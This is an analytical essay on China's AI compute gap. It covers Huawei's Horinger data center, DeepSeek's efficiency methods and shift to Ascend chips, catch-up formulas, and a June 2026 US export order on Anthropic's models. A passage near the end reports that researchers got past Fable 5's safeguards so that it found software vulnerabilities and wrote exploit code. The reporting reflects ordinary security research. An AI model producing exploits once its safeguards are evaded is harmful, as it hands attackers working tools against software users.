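Huawei doesn't say how many chips its data centers hold. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates the number for one of China's largest sites, in Inner Mongolia.

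They started with satellite images of the cooling equipment, because almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they worked out how much power each building could support. They excluded one zone of the campus because it had too little cooling for AI chips. That left four buildings with room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and three of them seemed to be running. In some images, for example, the cooling fans had colored "ghosts" that showed they were turning.

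Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) then estimates which chips are inside from Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip goes into use four months after its sale. It allows for empty racks by using a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the wider area. It estimates that there are about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together have the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and roughly what the 36,000 B200s planned for ByteDance's use in Malaysia would provide.

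The estimate's 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Nobody outside Huawei has checked which chips are in the buildings, and the method measures the chips' rated speed rather than the work they do.

The 7% figure also compares two sites rather than two countries. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger, and China spreads its chips over many data centers. If the country has the equivalent of 2.6 million H100s, as earlier figures suggest, Horinger has only about 3% of that computing power, and China's total would be about a fifth of America's. But most of the chips in that total probably came from Nvidia, so it doesn't show how well Huawei can replace Nvidia.

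Horinger is likely to fall further behind. Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, after Huawei opens a new building for Ascend 950s.

### DeepSeek moves its users to Ascend

The best evidence that Ascend chips can run popular models comes from DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers. On 1 December 2026 it published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950DT. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports DeepSeek's statement that the system handles large-scale traffic from real users.

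In DeepSeek's figures, the average request has 98,440 tokens, about the length of a novel, yet the median wait for the first word is 0.28 seconds. The model then generates about 138 tokens a second for each user.

Much of that speed comes from saving the calculations for text the system has already read, so that it doesn't repeat them when a user continues a long conversation. DeepSeek reuses saved calculations for 97.2% of the tokens it receives, so the chips process only about 2,800 new tokens in an average request. Nvidia chips can do the same. Still, a paid service is better evidence than a laboratory test, and DeepSeek puts its revenue at about 118 yuan (roughly $17) per chip per hour even at off-peak prices.

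DeepSeek didn't say how many Ascends it uses or what share of its traffic they carry. In a leaked talk with investors in July, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips and counted them as equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham finds this ratio reasonable for running models, and estimates that the 16,000 chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if they mostly ran the smaller Flash model. That is more than the 3 to 10 trillion a day that DeepSeek's paying customers seem to use.

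DeepSeek plans to build a cluster with at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, according to people familiar with the plan cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That would be half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make in 2026, so other Chinese companies might have to wait for theirs.

### Can Ascend chips train a model?

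Huawei's Ascend chips can train large models, but there is no good evidence yet that they have trained one of the best. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them and failed, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek used Ascend chips for some of the training of V4, released in April 2026. Nobody has said which part, but it may have been the later stages, in which a model mostly generates and scores answers, so the work is much like serving users.

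Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, is a stronger example. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips without having to go back to an earlier version. Meituan didn't name the chips, but Cunningham thinks their small memory points to Huawei's older 910B or something similar. The model uses only about 48 billion of its parameters for each token, so its training took roughly 10²⁵ operations, about 1.5 times as many as Apertus took.

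Cunningham estimates that training LongCat took 1.7 million chip-days, while the Apertus run took about 250,000. Per operation, LongCat needed four to five times as many chip-days as Apertus. The chips used for Apertus were themselves a generation behind Nvidia's best.

LongCat performs well below the leading models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is closer to them, and Cunningham calculates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could repeat its main training run in about 49 days, or between 33 and 146 days depending on how often the cluster breaks down. The same number of B300s might need only five days. At the speed assumed in the 49-day estimate, a run as large as Grok 4's would take the 50,000 Ascends nearly three years. A developer also needs chips for experiments, which can use several times as much computing power as the final run.

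DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. In September, DeepSeek released versions of several of its programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips, which other developers can now use.

### Do export controls speed up China's self-sufficiency?

According to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said at the company's 2025 conference that export controls had forced it to build a domestic supply chain. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research that also links US restrictions to greater Chinese self-reliance.

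The controls gave Chinese suppliers customers who would otherwise have bought foreign goods. Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025, by IDC's count. Shares in the memory maker CXMT rose nearly 500% on their first day of trading in 2026, and ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply deal with the company. The worldwide memory shortage surely helped CXMT as well. DeepSeek is also helping improve Huawei's software, much as Nvidia's customers helped improve CUDA.

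Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, adds that comparing single chips misses Huawei's strategy of building better systems out of weaker chips. This is a fair point about running models but less convincing for training, where large systems make the links between chips and the software matter more.

Supporters of export controls point to the number of chips. Somala and Bye (2026) conclude in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that controls limit Huawei's most important ways to catch up. SMIC can't make denser chips without better machines, and Huawei can't freely buy foreign HBM. In 2025 a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the US curbs, Geopolitechs reported in *Huawei Executive*. A year later, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Huawei brought forward one version of its next chip, the Ascend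 960, by nine months but admitted that it couldn't keep up with demand.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, because a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia is making this year.

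The main forecasts differ largely because they make different assumptions:

| Forecast | Source | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output stays around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 | Epoch AI | Huawei uses only Chinese HBM and makes no chips without HBM |
| Huawei makes 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028 | Epoch AI's optimistic case | China's HBM production grows 18-fold in four years |
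| Three million imported H200s would exceed what China can produce until 2028 or 2029 | Council on Foreign Relations | The United States sells that many in 2026 and China lets them in |

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack two layers of processor, which would fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. It is trying this first on phone chips, which are small and run cool. The first Ascend chip to use stacking is due in 2030. Nvidia's first stacked chips may arrive two years earlier, with denser layers.

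The two sides are partly talking about different controls. The ban on Nvidia's best chips sends customers to Huawei, while the limits on chipmaking machines and HBM restrict how many of those customers it can serve. For now the second effect looks stronger, because a company that already can't meet demand gains little from more demand. More customers could still help pay for new factories over time, but Beijing's limits on Nvidia imports would send Huawei many of those customers anyway.

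This could change if China learns to make its own extreme ultraviolet machines. Epoch AI doesn't expect that until after 2030. A participant in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, thinks China might do so by 2030, and could overtake the United States in computing power if American data centers also run short of electricity.

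## DeepSeek: how far better algorithms replace chips

A country that can't get enough chips can try to reduce the number it needs. DeepSeek is the best-known test of this. In December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose model trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 is the version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

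DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It was the same size as V3 but had extra training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers, which taught the model to reason at length before answering. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) rates R1's reasoning as equal to OpenAI's o1. Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion on 27 January, apparently because investors thought AI companies would soon need far fewer chips.

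### What $5.6 million paid for

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb used for Apertus gives its training compute:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about half of what Apertus took and less than 1% of what Grok 4 took. DeepSeek (2024) lists the chip time for each stage and assumes a rent of $2 an hour:

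| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training on instructions and reasoning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek says plainly that its $5.6 million figure for V3 excludes earlier research and trial runs, though many people took it to be the price of developing such a model. The figure also leaves out salaries, data and the cluster itself, which would have cost tens of millions of dollars to buy. It doesn't include R1's extra training either, though DeepSeek later put that at only $294,000.

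The trial runs may be the biggest omission. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and another that the shares were similar at Chinese companies. If DeepSeek's share was also 10%, the research compute behind V3 would have cost about $56 million.

The reported chip-hours are plausible, though some people doubted even those. The main run reportedly took 2.664 million chip-hours, which works out at about 343 trillion operations a second for each chip. That is 35% of the H800's rated speed on 16-bit numbers, slightly more than the Swiss engineers got from their chips. This doesn't prove that the reported total is correct, but DeepSeek wouldn't have needed a secret cluster to finish the run.

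Comparing DeepSeek's V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is fairer than comparing it with another company's whole budget. Training Llama took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, 11 times as many as V3, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates Llama's performance as comparable to V3's or worse.

### How V3 got by with less

Most of the saving over Llama comes from a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary model, every token uses every parameter. Most of V3's layers instead contain 256 small networks, called experts, plus one that all tokens use. For each token, the layer scores every expert, picks the eight with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. V3 therefore uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while Llama, which trained on about the same amount of text, uses all 405 billion of its parameters, 11 times as many.

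The design can fail if a layer keeps sending tokens to the same few experts, because the chips that hold the others then sit mostly idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek slightly lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones after each training step. It chooses experts by their adjusted scores but weights their outputs by the original scores, so the correction does less harm to the model's performance.

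A mixture-of-experts model saves arithmetic but not memory, because the chips still have to hold every expert. At one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, which is too much for a server with eight H100s (640 gigabytes) but fits on one with eight H20s (768 gigabytes). The H20 is slow at arithmetic but has a large memory, so it suits this kind of model fairly well.

DeepSeek also reduced the memory that each conversation needs. To write each new token, a model uses data it has stored about all the earlier ones, which saves it from processing them again. In a long conversation, this data can fill much of a chip's fast memory. V3 stores a compressed version in each layer and reconstructs the details when it needs them. This takes about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with about 516 for Llama. A 100,000-token document therefore takes up 7 gigabytes instead of 52, so the same chip can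 serve more users.

DeepSeek also did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, whereas developers usually trained large models with 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take half the memory, and an H800 can multiply them twice as fast. But an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values, so rounding errors can add up until training fails. To limit these errors, DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scale, added up the results at higher precision and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 bits or more. DeepSeek describes V3 as the first proof that this approach works for an extremely large model.

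Finally, DeepSeek worked around the H800's main weakness, its slow links to other chips, which are less than half as fast as the H100's. V3's experts sit on different chips, so training sends a lot of data between them. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that moves the data while the chips are calculating, which hides nearly all of the delay.

Software could make up for slow links between chips, whose speed the 2022 rules had limited, but it could not have made up for slow arithmetic. On 2,048 H20s running at the same share of their rated speed, V3's main run would have taken about a year instead of 54 days. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, didn't think clever engineering had overcome the chip restrictions. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him as saying that money had never been an obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

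### What the 2026 models add

DeepSeek's next major model, V4, used better methods and more compute. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek (2026). Those figures imply about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, three times as much as V3.

The savings are clearest with very long texts. With a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much attention memory.

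V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, is even more efficient. DeepSeek (2026) describes a network split into two halves. Most of the user's prompt goes through only the first half, so the model uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing. Layers also share cached data about earlier tokens and store it as 4-bit numbers. The main cache takes 890 bytes per token, so a million tokens need less than a gigabyte, compared with about 70 gigabytes using V3's method. This is especially useful to a company moving to Huawei's chips, because Huawei is short of fast memory.

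Training V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens took roughly 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of V4-Pro's total. DeepSeek compared the two models before the final stages of training and found them comparable in knowledge, reasoning and programming. If that is right, DeepSeek more than halved the compute it needed for this level of performance in about five months.

However, DeepSeek tends to rate its own models more favorably than outside testers do. It estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the gap at about eight months and found V4 similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

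The two sets of results differ mainly because of the choice of tests. On GPQA Diamond, a well-known set of hard science questions, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On an unpublished CAISI test of translating programs into other programming languages, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI works for the US government, which is competing with China, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, and DeepSeek couldn't have prepared V4 for a test it had never seen.

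V4 did better on price. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price, and V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests. Its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* concludes that V4 is not evidence that Chinese companies are closing the gap. That seems fair for V4, but V4.1-Flash is harder to judge. DeepSeek says it matches the best closed models on most tests, but not on agent tasks that need expert scientific knowledge.

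### Better methods help the leader too

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why efficient methods don't necessarily let a follower catch up. It distinguishes two effects. The first, the access effect, is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training a program to recognize images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 in 2021, thanks to better algorithms and cheaper computing.

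The performance effect means that a developer can train a better model on the same budget. This helps everyone, including the developer with the largest budget. Suppose one country has 100 units of compute and another has 10, and a new method makes training three times as efficient. The smaller country can now train models that used to take 30 units. The larger one can train models that would have taken 300, which nobody could build before. Both gain, but the larger country still has ten times as much compute.

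DeepSeek publishes its methods, so an American company with 50 times as many chips can read how V3 compresses the data it stores about earlier text and do the same.

The leader's advantage matters less for tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more compute would add almost nothing. Software that sorts letters for a tax office may reach a similar point, after which better methods only make it cheaper to run. But in direct competition, such as financial trading, Pilz and colleagues note that even a small lead can be worth a lot. I think the same is true of cyberattack and defense.

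### How long it takes to catch up

The two effects lead to a simple formula for the delay. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose the leader trains a model today with C operations at efficiency A. The follower has 1/k as much compute, and efficiency grows g-fold a year. After t years the follower matches today's leading model if:

(C ÷ k) × A × gᵗ = C × A

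gᵗ = k

t = ln k ÷ ln g

For a follower with a tenth of the compute (k = 10) and methods that triple in efficiency each year (g = 3), the delay is 2.30 ÷ 1.10, or about 2.1 years.

This rests on several assumptions:

- The follower learns every new method as soon as it exists. In practice companies keep some of them secret.
- A new method helps equally in small and large training runs.
- Performance depends only on effective compute, so the follower has enough data and skilled engineers.
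- The follower's compute stays the same. If it grew fivefold a year, like compute at the frontier, the delay would be ln 10 ÷ ln 15, or about 10 months.
- The target is the leader's model of today. By the time the follower matches it, the leader will have a better one, and whether the gap ever closes is a separate question.

The value of g is also uncertain. The usual figure of about 3 comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study for a yearly gain of 2 to 6 times. This is almost exactly the same interval in different units, so both figures probably come from the same study.

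Newer estimates tend to be higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability and also got faster progress than before, though "broadly consistent with prior work". Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates that cover the whole training process, including the later stages that the 2024 study left out. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a figure of about 6, and *The Closing Window* (2026) found published estimates as high as 60. The last column applies the formula to a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute:

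| Efficiency gain per year | Source | Time to match today's leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.3 years (1.2–4.0) |
| 3.5× | Cunningham and colleagues | 1.8 years |
| 6× | *From AGI to ASI* | 1.3 years |
| 10× | Cunningham and colleagues | 1 year |
| 60× | *The Closing Window* | 7 months |

DeepSeek's record suggests the formula can be too pessimistic. V4-Pro's main training run used about a fiftieth of the compute used for Grok 4. With g = 3, the formula predicts that DeepSeek would need 3.6 years to match Grok 4. But V4 came out nine months after Grok 4, and CAISI found it about as capable as GPT-5, which Ho and colleagues place slightly above Grok 4.

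This is only a rough check, because the figure for V4 leaves out its later training and xAI may not have used its compute very efficiently. The formula also doesn't account for the compute a follower can save by training on a stronger model's answers.

### Gains that need a large computer

New methods may not help equally at every scale, and the difference may hurt countries with few chips. Ho's 2024 study implied that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated which inventions were responsible.

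They started with a small version of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. They replaced one component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the newer components each made training less than twice as efficient. All the changes together, including the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, made it 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap.

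The researchers then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grew as the models got better, from 7.9-fold at a fairly easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending the trend to the largest runs of 2017 gives about 77-fold. The newer components, however, helped small and large Transformers about equally.

The other improvement whose benefit grew with scale was a better division of compute between parameters and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, a team at DeepMind showed that the amount of text should grow as fast as the number of parameters. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this correction rather than testing it, and found that it is small for small models and larger for big ones.

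At the compute levels of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The Transformer contributed 352-fold and the better balance 3.7-fold. Because gains multiply, their shares have to be worked out in logarithms:

(ln 352 + ln 3.7) ÷ ln 3,360 ≈ (5.9 + 1.3) ÷ 8.1 ≈ 88%

Everything else together made training only about 2.6 times as efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues summarize the result as progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. By the formula, a follower with a tenth of the compute would need 5.7 years at the lower rate and 2.5 years at the higher one. But V3's training run was hundreds of millions of times as large as the smallest runs in the experiments, so the lower rate is more of a problem for a university with a few servers than for DeepSeek or the Swiss supercomputing center.

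The 88% also depends on trends continuing far beyond the tested range, because V3 has more than 20,000 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiments. The analysis stops in 2023, before reasoning models like R1. Its estimate of a twofold gain from mixture of experts comes from earlier studies. V3's saving over Llama was much larger, but those two models also differ in their data and training.

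*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that technical progress matters most below the frontier, which is compatible with the previous result. The best models improved mainly because their developers used far more compute, nearly 5,000 times as much over the period studied. Developers of smaller models had no such increase, so better methods account for more of their progress. The study also finds that some of the gains are specific to individual companies, so followers don't get every method at once.

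### Would a developer with few chips find different methods?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues accepted that past progress had favored large training runs but suggested another reason. Developers expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would use it well. A developer that expected its compute to stay the same might look for methods that work well in small runs, and might find them.

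Some better methods help only if the developer also has more compute. In an extreme case, a model's ability would equal T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods. If both are 10, ability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because the developer lacks the compute to use the better methods. Doubling T as well raises ability to 400. If all progress were like this, a country with a fixed number of chips would soon stop gaining from new methods. A counterargument is that its researchers would have every reason to look for methods that don't need more compute.

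Some evidence supports them. By their figures, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year for a model that is tiny by today's standards, well above the small-scale rate of 1.5. Programmers have competed to speed up this task, so fast progress at small scale seems possible when people aim for it. But this is one well-defined task, and the methods may not carry over to others.

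Jin and colleagues found that the efficient methods Chinese researchers turned to after the 2022 export controls included compressing models, running them more cheaply and adapting them by changing only a few parameters. These methods mostly make an existing model cheaper to use or adapt, as do V4.1-Flash's memory savings. So far, China's chip shortage seems to have led more to AI that is cheap to run than to ways of training a leading model on a small computer.

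### The compute it takes to find better methods

Developing better algorithms also takes chips, because researchers have to test each idea with its own training run, and most ideas fail. If final runs really take only a tenth of a developer's research compute, a country that buys just enough chips to train one model has none left for the research that would let it train the next one with less compute.

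Small tests can also mislead. OpenAI's wrong advice in 2020 was based partly on experiments with models that were too small. Developers who followed it made their models too large and trained them on too little text. DeepMind later corrected the mistake with a larger set of experiments.

It is unclear how far talented people can make up for a lack of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that tried to measure this from changes in wages and chip prices, but its results were inconclusive. AI systems now do some of the research, and they need chips to run. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI programming tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

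Spending more on this automated research doesn't always help. When the research group METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small model, the agents found cheap improvements at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars on computing. Human programmers kept finding improvements at higher spending. Good researchers are therefore still useful to a country, especially if they can read what others publish.

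### Why cheaper AI can increase demand for chips

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. The same could happen with AI. If a new method cuts the compute for a task by two thirds and people run the task five times as often, total compute use rises by 67%.

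R1 shows one way this can happen. Its extra training was cheap, but it writes out long reasoning before it answers, and every token takes computing power. V4.1-Flash could have a similar effect. DeepSeek hopes its lower costs will let many more people use AI agents, which may read hundreds of thousands of tokens in one job.

Efficiency can also raise demand through investment. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) adds that each improvement from scale alone takes more compute than the last. Without steady gains in efficiency, developers would eventually find the next large training run too expensive to be worthwhile.

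The record since 2022 fits this, though it doesn't prove it. According to figures that Jin and colleagues cite, running a model as capable as GPT-3.5 became more than 280 times cheaper in the two years to October 2024, while the world's stock of AI compute kept growing rapidly. The investors who sold Nvidia's shares over R1 were wrong about at least the next two years, as Nvidia's data center revenue roughly tripled between the quarter when R1 came out and the quarter to October 2026. Demand might have grown that much anyway, since companies were also building larger models and finding new uses for them.

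Better algorithms clearly benefit a country that already owns chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the price of running open-weight models at a fixed level of performance falls 3.2-fold a year. If a hospital's costs fell at that rate, the same servers could handle about three times as many requests after a year. A country that still has to buy or rent chips may gain less, because it competes for them with everyone else who has found new uses for them.

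DeepSeek is in the second position. It has spent two years cutting the compute and memory its models need, but Shan and Patel wrote in October 2026 that it still "cannot buy the compute it needs".

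## June 2026: foreign users lose access to Anthropic's top models

A country can also leave both the chips and the training to someone else and pay to use a finished model over the internet. Most countries depend on this for the best models. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone that night.

### Why answers can replace chips

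Suppose a model writes 20,000 tokens a day for each of a ministry's 500 staff, or 10 million tokens in total. Moonshot AI charges $15 per million tokens written by its Kimi K3 model, according to its *Kimi K3* (2026), so the answers would cost $150 a day, plus a charge for the text the model reads. To run a private copy, the ministry could rent 32 H100s from the cloud company Hyperstack at $64 an hour, or $1,536 a day. By this estimate, the ministry would need about ten times as many answers before its own copy became cheaper.

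Moonshot can sell so cheaply because thousands of customers share its chips, while the ministry's own chips would sit idle at night. The buyer doesn't need a training cluster either.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, which was for the general public, blocks many requests that could help hackers. Mythos 5 blocks fewer, and was available only to a small group of partners for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

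The order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access to both models for all customers, including Americans. Customers could still use its older models.

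The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its findings are right, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could easily get elsewhere.

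Companies that used the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud lost them too, because the order applied to the supplier of the model. For the same reason, a sovereign cloud would not have helped. Allied governments lost a tool for cyber defense, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes.

Access came back in stages. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) gives the number of organizations in the third row:

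| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Customers worldwide | A small group of partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved companies and institutions |
| 1 July | Customers worldwide | Approved US organizations, with talks under way about others, including foreign partners |

The US Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Foreign customers have been able to buy Fable 5 since 1 July, and Anthropic has released newer versions. In return for the change, Anthropic promised, among other things, to give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas important to national security, and to tell officials about serious ways around its safeguards.

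Other companies have made similar arrangements. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. Foreign customers' access to a new American model may therefore depend on talks they have no part in.

### A new use of export law

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. These letters usually concern specific buyers, such as a firm that might supply a weapons program. Just Security calls this one unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national.

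Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds. The department can put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It can also require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm sees a factual basis for that concern in the models' reported capabilities, but knows of no earlier case in which such a risk justified a worldwide licence requirement.

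In the letter, the department also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. This contradicted its earlier opinions on cloud services, and it did not wait for the Remote Access Security Act. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority. Lifting the requirement did not settle whether it had. In its November rule on data centers abroad, BIS went back to controlling shipments.

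### Changes and terms

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it stops a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card reports that such substitutions affected 35% of Fable 5's tasks on a test of very long programming jobs. Moonshot is a competitor and this is only one test, but the figure shows how often a customer may pay for one model and get another.

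The buyer also has to accept the seller's terms. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, which could be a problem for a hospital. On several subscription plans, customers could use only half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 in the first week of July, and after that had to buy credits. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they are.

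### How many chips one copy of Kimi K3 needs

Open-weight models are the obvious protection against losing access, because nobody can withdraw a file that a government has already downloaded. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) made this argument three months before the order. It also said that the cost of running models was approaching zero, but the best open models, such as Kimi K3, still need a lot of hardware.

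Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5's return, and released its parameters on 27 July. It has 2.8 trillion of them and uses 104 billion for each token. Most are 4-bit numbers, which take half a byte each:

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 GB

Hyperstack measured the actual files at 1,561 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* explains that they are larger partly because some components, such as those that relate each token to earlier ones, use higher precision.

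Dividing 1,561 by a chip's memory gives the smallest number of chips that can hold the model. The last column is from SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running it with a popular open-source program:

| Chip | Memory per chip | Fewest that can hold K3 | Recommended for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 9 | 16 |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 |
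| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Up to 144 GB | 11 | 32 |

The recommended numbers are higher because servers usually hold eight chips and each conversation also takes up memory. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) likewise names eight B300s, or eight of AMD's MI355X chips, as the easiest choice.

At about $40,000 each, eight B300s would cost $320,000, which almost any government could afford. But one copy of the model serves a limited number of people, and Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 chips to run it efficiently. Those 64 chips would cost about $2.6 million, not including the network, building and power. The government also has to buy the chips before it needs them, since a dispute that cuts off a foreign model could cut off chip sales too.

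### How far K3 is behind

K3 comes close to Fable 5 on Moonshot's own tests. It scores 93.5% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, compared with Fable's 92.6%, but 43.5% on the harder Humanity's Last Exam, compared with Fable's 53.3%. Moonshot says K3 is still behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

The gap is wider in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 together in July (CAISI, 2026). In one test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. In another, they attacked a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

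| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws that let the model run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
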